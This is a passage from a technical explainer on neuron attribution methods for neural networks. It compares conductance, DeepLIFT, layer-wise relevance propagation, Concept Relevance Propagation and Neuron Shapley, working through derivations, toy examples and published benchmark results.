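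The proof that the conductances of a layer add up to the change in the score takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S(x) - S(x') &= \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,dt \\
&= \int_0^1 \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \sum_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,dt \\
&= \sum_j \mathrm{Cond}_j
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the completeness property of integrated gradients. The second applies the chain rule, which splits each input's gradient into one part for every neuron in the layer. The third changes the order of the sums.

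The second line is valid only if everything the image contributes to the score passes through the layer. In ResNet-50, the output of a block satisfies this condition. Conductances computed at the block's last filters, before the network adds the shortcut, would generally add up to the wrong total, because the shortcut carries part of the signal around those filters.

### A faster formula

Conductance in its original form takes a great deal of computation. A backward pass gives the gradient of one number with respect to everything before it, so finding how every pixel affects every neuron takes a separate pass for each neuron. For the last block of ResNet-50, with 100,352 neurons and 150,528 input values, this requires about 15 billion gradients at every step along the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their implementation had to add several gradient operators and did not scale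 well, so they limited their ablation test to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that most of this work is unnecessary if one only wants the total for each neuron. On the straight line, x_i − x′_i is the rate at which input i changes with t. Multiplying it by the neuron's gradient for that input, and adding up over all inputs, therefore gives the rate at which the neuron itself changes:

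$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i} = \sum_i \frac{dx_i}{dt}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i} = \frac{da_j}{dt}$$

Putting this into the definition removes the pixels from the formula:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{da_j}{dt}\,dt$$

This is an integral along a path through the hidden layer, the path that the layer's activations take as the image brightens. To compute it, one divides the line into n steps, with images x⁽⁰⁾ to x⁽ⁿ⁾, and adds up gradient times change in activation:

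$$\mathrm{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\,\Big[a_j\big(x^{(k)}\big) - a_j\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big]$$

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which cover all the neurons in the layer. Shrikumar and colleagues call this version Neuron Integrated Gradients. It gives the same totals as conductance but not the breakdown by pixel, which Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted so they could show which part of the image a neuron was using.

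Captum computes conductance in almost the same way, but takes the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end. It uses 50 steps by default and can report how far the total is from the true change in the score. Spacing the steps evenly can waste many of them on parts of the path where the output barely changes. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026), a study of text-ranking models, describes a later variant, Integrated Decision Gradients, that takes most of its samples where the model's decision changes.

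### A straight line in pixels or in activations

Another way to apply integrated gradients to a hidden layer is to record its activations for the black image and for the photograph, then move in a straight line from the first set to the second, as if the activations were inputs. Captum calls this Layer Integrated Gradients, a name easy to confuse with Neuron Integrated Gradients. Conductance instead moves the pixels in a straight line, which usually makes the activations change nonlinearly. For example, a neuron may stay at zero until the image reaches 60% brightness and then rise quickly.

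Internal influence and conductance give the same attributions in the last block of ResNet-50, because the gradients there are constant. Both give the floppy-ear neuron an attribution of 0.04 relative to the black image. In earlier layers, the two methods can give different results.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against the straight line in activations. Suppose the score is x₁ × x₂, both inputs go from 0 to 1, and the hidden layer contains a₁ = x₁² and a₂ = x₂. The score is then √a₁ × a₂. Integrated gradients gives each input a credit of 1/2. Since a₁ depends only on x₁, and x₁ affects the score only through a₁, they argue that a₁ should get the same credit as x₁.

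- **Straight line in pixels (conductance).** At time t, a₁ = t² and a₂ = t. The gradient for a₁ is a₂ / (2√a₁) = 1/2 all along the path, and a₁ rises by 1, so its conductance is 1/2.
- **Straight line in activations.** At time t, a₁ = a₂ = t. The gradient for a₁ is √t / 2, and its average is 1/3. Neuron a₁ gets 1/3 and a₂ gets 2/3.

The paper gives 2/3 for a₁ because it drops a factor of 1/2, but its conclusion still holds, since neither 2/3 nor the correct value equals 1/2. The paper proves more generally that no single path chosen without regard to the layers below can always agree with integrated gradients computed on the pixels. It doesn't prove that conductance is the only method that can.

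However, conductance can be nonzero for a neuron that is inactive on both the black image and the photograph. Suppose a neuron responds to dim images. Its activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where its gradient is 0.5, and falls back to 0 in the second half, where other neurons have reduced its gradient to 0.1. Its conductance is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, but setting it to zero on the photograph would change nothing. A straight line in activations would give it zero attribution, because its activation is the same at both ends. Conductance includes the effects of activation changes all along the path, and some of these may have little to do with how the network processes the photograph itself.

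Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. Some researchers instead use a similar method, which averages the gradient along the input path and multiplies that average by the neuron's total change in activation. This is a good approximation if the activation changes at a steady rate, but it would give the dim-image neuron an attribution of zero.

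Arora and colleagues also report benchmark results for finding the parts of the language model Llama 3.1 that matter for a task. The average error was 0.10 for this relative of conductance, 0.16 for a method that follows a straight line in activations, and 0.08 for a method that uses a single gradient. These results suggest that using more gradients doesn't always give a better answer, but they are weak evidence about neurons in vision networks because the benchmark scores connections between large components.

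### Three networks with one neuron

Dhamdhere and colleagues use tiny networks to show how the simpler measures can fail. Each network has one input x, one hidden neuron a and a baseline of x = 0. Two of the printed examples contain errors. The first has "max" where the description requires "min", and the second uses an input of 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, for which activation times gradient is correctly zero. The table corrects both errors.

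| | Saturation | Overshoot | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron | a = 2x | a = x | a = −x |
| Output | min(a, 1) | max(a − 1, 0) | a |
| Input | x = 1 | x = 1 + ε | x = 1 |
| **Change in output from baseline** | **1** | **ε** | **−1** |
| Activation | 2 | 1 + ε | −1 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 1 + ε | −1 |
| Internal influence along the path | 0.5 | ε / (1 + ε) | 1 |
| Conductance | 1 | ε | −1 |

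In the saturation example, the output stops rising when the activation reaches 1, halfway along the path. The gradient at the end of the path is zero, so activation times gradient is zero, even though the neuron is responsible for the whole output. Conductance is 1, because it multiplies a gradient of 1 by the activation's rise from 0 to 1 and adds nothing after that. Internal influence is 0.5, the average of a gradient of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second.

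The overshoot example has the opposite problem. If ε is 0.1, the output is 0.1, because the neuron has just passed the threshold at 1. Activation times gradient treats the final slope as if it had applied from zero and gives 1.1, which is eleven times too high. In the last example, the neuron decreases by 1 and lowers the output, but its gradient and internal influence are both +1.

Saturation also shows why the number of steps matters. With five steps, the activation takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, and the gradients at these points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 1, so the completeness check is off by 0.2. With 50 steps, the error is at most 0.04.

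These examples are weaker evidence for conductance than they look, because they don't test the hard part, which is dividing credit properly among several neurons. When a layer has only one neuron, any method that satisfies completeness must assign that neuron the whole change in the output.

Leino and colleagues also distinguish attribution, the amount of the output credited to a neuron, from influence, the sensitivity of the output to that neuron, and see no reason why influences should add up to a particular total. On this view, the +1 in the last example is correct because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output. They add that some measures of power in game theory also lack completeness, and that integrated gradients may depend on images unlike any the network normally receives.

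The choice between internal influence and conductance depends on the question. Dividing the labrador score among neurons requires taking their activations into account, which internal influence doesn't do. Internal influence more directly measures which detectors would raise the score if they fired more strongly. The objection about unusual images is harder to answer, because a photograph at 5% brightness is a strange input and conductance includes the network's response to it.

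### Tests on GoogLeNet

The ablation test in which activation strength had a correlation of 0.07 covered 5,484 filters across nine layers of GoogLeNet. For each of four measures, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed the ten filters that the measure ranked highest, one by one. They ran a similar test on a small convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The table shows how well each measure correlated with the drops in the score.

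| Measure | GoogLeNet | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The negative number for internal influence shows that the wrong-sign problem occurs in real networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace it to the word vectors at the sentiment network's input. The vectors' values are mostly negative, and internal influence leaves them out of the calculation. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested only the version that averages along a path from a baseline, whereas Leino and colleagues averaged over images of a class to find their experts, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

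Activation times gradient did best on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this an artefact, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. Their removal test also uses a different baseline from conductance. They removed a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, which forces its output to zero, and activation times gradient estimates the effect of that change. Conductance measures the change from a black image, on which a filter can be active.

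The word "artefact" seems too dismissive. The measure with a correlation of 0.92 is the better choice for predicting the effect of removing one filter, especially as it needs only one backward pass. Conductance should have the advantage when several redundant filters are removed together, but the correlations can't show this because each removal involved a single filter.

In a second test, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters together, starting from the highest conductance. They had to remove 3.7 filters on average before the network changed its label. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images. The researchers did not report the same test for activation times gradient, the strongest competing method.

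The small number is impressive, but the four filters may not contain all the evidence for a label, since the label changes as soon as another class scores higher. The filters also came from nine layers, and conductance distributes the full score separately within each layer, so an early filter and a later one that depends on it can both receive credit for the same floppy ear.

In a third test, the researchers used each measure to choose filters for a new classifier. They took four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random selections. Using about 30 images per label, they found the filters with the highest total scores and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. They then tested it on about 20 other images per label. The table shows the accuracy over all four sets, in per cent, where guessing would give 20%.

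| Measure used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Activation × gradient | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance was best at every size, by 12 points with five filters and by 3.4 points with twenty. The 3.4-point difference is about a dozen images, so it could partly be chance. For water vessels, internal influence was slightly ahead with 15 filters, at 72.0% against 70.7%.

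This test measures something different from ablation. A filter can help a new classifier recognise meerkats even if GoogLeNet hardly uses it for that purpose. The 2019 version of the paper nevertheless relies on this test, a similar test on text, and the theoretical arguments, and leaves the ablation study out of its main text.

### Defined for neurons, tested on filters

The formulas for conductance all apply to a single neuron, but Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance only on whole filters, adding up the scores of each filter's neurons. In a layer with 14 × 14 positions, a filter's score is the sum of 196 numbers. If half of them were too high by 0.1 and half too low by 0.1, the sum would still be right. A correlation of 0.79 for filters is therefore weak evidence that conductance can identify the right positions.

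Later work has mostly kept to larger units as well. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients to hidden neurons in ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten steps per image, and reduced the results to one number per channel. At every layer they examined, contributions were concentrated in a smaller share of channels than activation was. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) goes further, combining conductances into scores for whole blocks.

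Shrikumar and colleagues came closest to a test on neurons. In each of two convolutional layers of a network for handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image. They set all of these neurons to their values on the black image at once and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. The test uses the same baseline as conductance and removes neurons as a group, so the two objections to the GoogLeNet test don't apply.

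Conductance still did no better than a single gradient multiplied by each neuron's difference from its black-image activation. Its average error was 457.9 in the first layer and 255.5 in the second, compared with 457.3 and 255.3 for the single gradient. DeepLIFT, an older method, did better than both. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 didn't help. With 10 steps, conductance took 564 seconds and the single gradient took 14, although Shrikumar and colleagues say that better batching would narrow the gap. They warn that the two methods may not perform equally on other networks, because a single gradient fails when neurons saturate. Their test measured only the total for a large group of neurons, so it can't show whether any one neuron's score was right.

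## DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Conductance takes gradients at many points between a black image and the photograph, whereas DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use a single backward pass. They divide the target score at the output among the neurons of the layer below, then divide each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it, and repeat this down to the pixels. Both methods were designed mainly to produce pixel heatmaps, but they also give every hidden neuron a share of the score, which serves as its neuron attribution.

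### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which uses differences from a reference instead of gradients. DeepLIFT first runs the network on a reference image, such as a black one, and records each neuron's reference activation a⁰. It then takes the difference between the target's scores on the actual image and the reference image, S − S⁰, and divides it among the neurons according to how their activations differ from their reference activations.

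Each neuron has a multiplier m, which is its contribution divided by its difference a − a⁰. The multiplier does the job of a gradient, but for a finite change, and multipliers chain backwards through the network as gradients do:

$$m_i = \sum_j m_{i \to j}\, m_j, \qquad C_i = m_i\,(a_i - a_i^0)$$

Here m_{i→j} links neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, m_j links neuron j to the target score, and C_i is the attribution of neuron i. The attributions in a layer add up to S − S⁰, so DeepLIFT satisfies completeness.

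For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. The bias is the same on both images and gets no credit. For a nonlinearity f with input z, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input:

$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

If z is almost equal to z⁰, the gradient replaces this ratio to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The two redundant floppy-ear detectors, with the score 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), show why the ratio helps. As both activations go from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and each detector gets an attribution of 0.5, even though the gradient on the photograph is zero. Integrated gradients gives the same answer but has to sample gradients along the path. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods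 for Deep Neural Networks*, found that Rescale is usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, especially for simple models. The two can differ because Rescale averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately, and the product of averages generally differs from the average of the product.

### RevealCancel

Rescale has trouble when one neuron cancels another. Suppose that an output needs two detectors and equals the smaller of their activations, a and b. A network can compute this with one ReLU:

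$$\min(a, b) = a - \max(0,\, a - b)$$

With a = 3, b = 2 and references of zero, the ReLU's input and output are both 1, so its multiplier is 1. For the ReLU's output, Rescale therefore assigns a credit of 3 to a and −2 to b. The network subtracts that output from a, so a ends up with 3 − 3 = 0 and b, the smaller activation, gets the full credit of 2.

The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative parts of the ReLU's input separately. It measures the effect of the positive part, Δ⁺, once on its own and once after adding the negative part, Δ⁻, and takes the average:

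$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta^+) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta^-+\Delta^+) - f(z^0+\Delta^-)\big]$$

The formula for Δy⁻ is the same with the signs exchanged. In the example, Δ⁺ is 3 and comes from a, and Δ⁻ is −2 and comes from b. Adding 3 first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so Δy⁺ is the average, 2. Adding −2 first has no effect, and adding it second lowers the output from 3 to 1, so Δy⁻ is −1.

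| | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|
| Credit to a for the ReLU's output | 3 | 2 |
| Credit to b for the ReLU's output | −2 | −1 |
| Final score of a | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Final score of b | 0 − (−2) = 2 | 0 − (−1) = 1 |

Averaging over orders is the idea behind Shapley values, applied here to only two groups of inputs.

Integrated gradients agrees with Rescale on this example. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer giving one input all the credit over splitting it equally. The better choice depends on what the scores are for. Setting either neuron to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0, so a score of 0 for a greatly understates the effect of ablating it. RevealCancel's scores also understate the effect of ablation, but they rank the two neurons equally. But lowering a from 3 to 2.5 doesn't change the output, and a score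 of 0 describes that correctly.

The problem also occurs in trained networks. In a simulation by Shrikumar and colleagues, a network had to decide whether two short patterns both occurred in a DNA sequence. Rescale, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the reference sometimes gave no positive credit to a pattern that was clearly present. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this. On the convolutional layers it added noise, probably because a filter that doesn't fire may have received only noise, and RevealCancel can still give credit to the positive part of that noise. The DeepLIFT software later made Rescale the default for convolutional layers and RevealCancel the default for fully connected ones.

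### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP is two years older and needs no reference image. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the target score itself as the "relevance" of the output. Suppose that neuron j receives z_ij = a_i w_ij from each neuron i in the layer below, and that z_j is the sum of these inputs and the bias b_j. The basic rule divides the relevance of neuron j in proportion to what each neuron sent:

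$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

For example, if two neurons send 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2 and no bias, they receive relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to the original 2. If this property, called conservation, holds everywhere, the relevance in every layer adds up to the target score.

Relevance is not fully conserved across the neurons when there is a bias. With a bias of 2 in the same example, z_j is 4, the two neurons receive 1.5 and −0.5, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.

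The basic rule is also unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 5 and −4.99 would split a relevance of 1 into 500 and −499. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4. They add up to only 0.09, so the stabiliser has absorbed 91% of the relevance. Bach and colleagues also give a rule that divides relevance separately among positive and negative inputs, with weights α and β that add up to 1. This rule needs no stabiliser, though biases can still absorb relevance. Setting α = 1 gives what is often called the z⁺ rule, in which only positive inputs receive relevance. A sweep that uses the z⁺ rule throughout can't show that a channel lowers the labrador score.

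Normalisation layers need special handling when propagating relevance. Batch normalisation uses fixed constants in a trained network, so it can be merged with a neighbouring layer beforehand, as *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) does. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales activations by their spread on each input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that activation times gradient never conserves relevance through such a layer, because doubling all the activations leaves the layer's output almost unchanged, so their attributions sum to almost zero.

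Ancona and colleagues showed that, for a network of weighted sums and nonlinearities, each method is ordinary backpropagation with the derivative at each nonlinearity replaced by another factor. The table gives the version for a hidden neuron.

| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Multiplied at the end by |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | slope of f at z | a |
| LRP, basic rule | f(z) / z | a |
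| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | a − a⁰ |

For a ReLU, f(z) / z is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, the same as its slope. So in a plain ReLU network, LRP with the basic rule equals activation times gradient. It assigns zero to each of the redundant floppy-ear detectors and the whole score to the bias.

Other LRP rules can do better than a gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradients in a standard estimate of the effect of swapping activations with LRP's factors. In language models, this predicted the effects of actual swaps more accurately and still needed only two forward passes and one backward pass. How well LRP predicts an intervention's effect therefore depends a lot on which rules the researcher uses in which layers.

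### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a different objection, that DeepLIFT and LRP may lack implementation invariance. An attribution method has this property if it always gives the same scores for functionally equivalent networks, which are networks that give the same output for every input. Gradients have it because they depend only on the function a network computes. Scores from DeepLIFT and LRP can also depend on the steps the network uses to compute that function.

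Their example consists of two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where f and g both output 0. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a reference of zero, the input to f's outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so Rescale uses a multiplier of 0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1.

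| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in f | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, bias counted in z_j | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| LRP, bias left out of z_j | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also fails implementation invariance, though the table shows that this depends on the version of LRP. The basic rule is invariant because it equals activation times gradient here, but it doesn't conserve relevance. Leaving out the bias makes the rule conserve relevance, but it is then no longer invariant.

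They attribute the failure to ratios of finite changes not obeying the chain rule, but along a single chain of neurons the ratios cancel perfectly. The problem arises when several inputs feed into a nonlinearity, because the rules must then specify how to split the change among them.

Implementation invariance must be adapted for hidden neurons, since two equivalent networks may not have the same neurons. The sensible version keeps the network fixed up to the neuron's layer and compares two ways of computing the same output from that layer. A floppy-ear neuron's attribution, for example, shouldn't change if the layers above it are rewritten to compute the same function.

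*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) modified VGG19 by hand to show how badly LRP can misattribute. It started with a version of the network in which some image regions have no connection to the target score, then added a linear layer in which signals from those regions appear in pairs that cancel. The new layer left the output unchanged for every image, but LRP with the z⁺ rule moved nearly all its attribution to the disconnected regions, because the rule counts the positive half of each pair and ignores the negative half. Training is unlikely to produce such a layer, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical error.

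Multiplication causes a more ordinary version of the problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4, with an LRP rule that splits relevance equally between two factors. Computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24. Unlike plain convolutional networks, attention layers multiply activations with each other.

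### The MNIST comparison

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a handwritten-digit test that provides a direct comparison for judging whether DeepLIFT's lack of implementation invariance makes it worse in practice. They used a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, trained on MNIST, and found that conductance did no better than a single gradient.

The test reset the 10% of a layer's neurons furthest from their black-image values and compared the change in the output with the sum of their scores. The output was the highest class score before the softmax minus the average score of all classes. Subtracting the average makes sense because a neuron that raises every class score equally does not change the probabilities. The table gives the mean absolute errors and running times.

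| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

Default DeepLIFT reduced the error by 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second. Almost all of the gain must come from RevealCancel, since DeepLIFT with Rescale alone did about as well as a single gradient. The gain may be larger in the second layer because that layer comes directly before the fully connected layer, where the default uses RevealCancel.

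Default DeepLIFT was also 37 times as fast as conductance with ten steps, but this ratio overstates the difference between the methods. Using ten times as many steps only doubled conductance's running time, which suggests that most of the 564 seconds it took with ten steps was overhead. The implementation processed only one image per batch.

This was a very small test, with one network, one easy dataset, and one way of choosing which neurons to remove. Two of its three authors also invented DeepLIFT. The test may have been poorly suited to showing conductance's strengths, because the 2017 DeepLIFT paper found that integrated gradients and a single gradient do equally well on MNIST pixels, and concluded that saturation is uncommon there. I don't expect the 43% to hold for ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer and no ReLU after it, so DeepLIFT's default settings would never apply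 RevealCancel.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Like other pixel heatmaps, an LRP heatmap mixes the effects of all the channels. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate these effects by restricting the backward sweep to chosen channels. The method, CRP, adds one factor to the basic rule:

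$$R_{i\leftarrow(x,y,k)} = \frac{z_{i(x,y,k)}}{z_{(x,y,k)}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[k \in \theta] \cdot R_{(x,y,k)}$$

The set θ contains the chosen channels, and the new factor is 1 for neurons in those channels and 0 for the rest. To explain the floppy-ear channel's part in the labrador score, one runs LRP down to that channel's layer, sets the relevance of every other channel there to zero, and continues to the pixels. This leaves the forward pass unchanged, whereas ablation changes the activations in later layers.

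The sweep gives a heatmap for the channel, and the channel's total score is the sum of its neurons' relevance. In the last block of ResNet-50, the floppy-ear channel has a weight of 0.98 and an average activation of 1.0, so its score under the basic rule is 0.98, the same as its ablation effect. CRP keeps or drops all the positions of a channel together. Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each channel stands for one concept, but acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept jointly.

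One way to find out what a channel responds to is to collect the images on which it has the highest relevance for a class, instead of the highest activation. This can distinguish channels that would look redundant from their activations alone. Four channels in a VGG-16 network all responded to buttons on laptops and remote controls, but two channels for round buttons received positive relevance for "remote control" and negative relevance for "laptop", while a channel for keyboard layouts did the opposite.

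Achtibat and colleagues also used CRP to trace a watermark that VGG-16 had learned to associate with safes. They set the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark's region of one photograph to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. One of these channels also detected watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops and can openers. The network used the same channel legitimately for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could harm other classes. The test was useful for debugging, but a test on one photograph is little evidence of how accurately relevance predicts the effect of ablation in general.

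Their largest test was a user study with 25 people per method, recruited online. Participants used the explanations to judge whether a black border around an image had affected a classifier's prediction.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a heatmap from a late layer | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

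Guessing would give 50%. Participants rated CRP's explanations the least clear, and those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident despite doing worst. CRP's advantage could come partly from the example images, which the other methods didn't provide. The study shows that CRP's explanations as a whole help people find a known flaw, but it doesn't show that the channel scores are right.

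Later work has mostly kept the channel as the unit. *LLEXICORP* (2025) builds explanations for end users from the relevant channels, heatmaps and example images that CRP supplies. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends CRP from classifiers to models that outline or locate objects. A 2026 reproducibility study on spurious correlations describes repeating the sweep with different channels to search for concepts a model shouldn't rely on. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP beyond images, to a convolutional network for DNA, treating each filter as a concept and summing its relevance over positions in the sequence.

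*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) defines relevance for any set of neurons. This generalizes the step from neurons to channels, since a channel is the set of neurons at all its positions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) combines relevance scores with a searchable map of what each component encodes, built with a model such as CLIP, which links images to text.

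Relevance scores can also guide pruning, the permanent removal of filters that a network doesn't need. The simplest approach is to rank all the filters once and delete them in order, starting with the least relevant, but each deletion changes the relevance of the filters that remain. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) therefore describes a procedure that removes 5% of the filters at a time and recalculates the ranking before removing more.

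## Shapley values and regression on random removals

Two methods account for a filter's dependence on other filters when scoring it. Neuron Shapley averages the filter's effect over many versions of the network in which some of the other filters have been removed. COAR removes thousands of random sets of filters, one set at a time, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

### The Shapley value

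Lloyd Shapley introduced the value named after him in 1953, as a fair way to divide a group's reward among its members. Here the members are the units of a network. N is the set of all n units, and V(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S work normally and fixed values replace the others. When unit i joins the set S, it adds V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), its marginal contribution. The Shapley value is the average marginal contribution over all orders in which the units could join:

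$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient is the number of sets of a given size, so every size counts equally in the average.

Suppose two units help only together, so that V is 1 with both and 0 otherwise. Unit 1 adds 0 in the half of the orders where it joins first and 1 in the half where it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1/2, as is unit 2's. The table compares this case with that of two redundant units, like the floppy-ear detectors, where either one is enough.

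| | Help only together | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| V with neither unit | 0 | 0 |
| V with one unit | 0 | 1 |
| V with both units | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing one unit | 1 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of each unit** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

Single removal gives the first pair a total credit of 2 and the second pair a total of 0, although the performance to be divided is 1 in both cases. The Shapley values correctly sum to 1, but they are the same in both columns, so a value of 1/2 doesn't show whether removing that unit would eliminate the performance or leave it unchanged.

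Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley value with three axioms. A unit must get zero if it never changes the performance, whichever other units are present. Two units that are interchangeable in every set must get equal shares. If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each unit's share must be the sum of its shares under the two. Because of the third axiom, several hospitals could each compute the values on their own patients and add them up without sharing any data.

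They also require the shares to add up to the performance of the full network, V(N). Strictly, the shares add up to V(N) − V(∅), because the contributions along any order sum to the difference in performance between the full network and the empty one. Subtracting V(∅) hardly matters for ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time, but it matters more for a two-class classifier, which can get half of its answers right with no working filters.

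The proof that no other division satisfies the axioms starts from very simple performance measures. Let u_R be 1 if all the units in a set R are present, and 0 otherwise. The first two axioms force each unit in R to get 1/|R| and every other unit to get nothing. Any V is a weighted sum of such measures, so the third axiom settles the rest. For the redundant pair,

$$V = u_{\{1\}} + u_{\{2\}} - u_{\{1,2\}}$$

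and unit 1 gets 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2. The coefficient of the last term measures the interaction between the units. It is −1 for the redundant pair and +1 for the pair that helps only together. The Shapley value splits this term equally between the two units, which is how it loses the difference between the columns of the table.

### How Neuron Shapley works

The "neurons" in Neuron Shapley are channels. The performance V can be any measurement of a network, including its result on a single image. The experiments always measure V over a dataset, for example as accuracy. The Shapley values therefore describe what a channel does for the network in general, whereas conductance starts from one photograph.

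Ghorbani and Zou put the filters of all layers into one game, because scoring each layer separately would miss the interactions between layers. Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters and therefore 2^17,216 possible sets, so they estimate the values by sampling:

1. Compute each filter's mean output over a set of validation images. To remove a filter, write this mean in place of its output.
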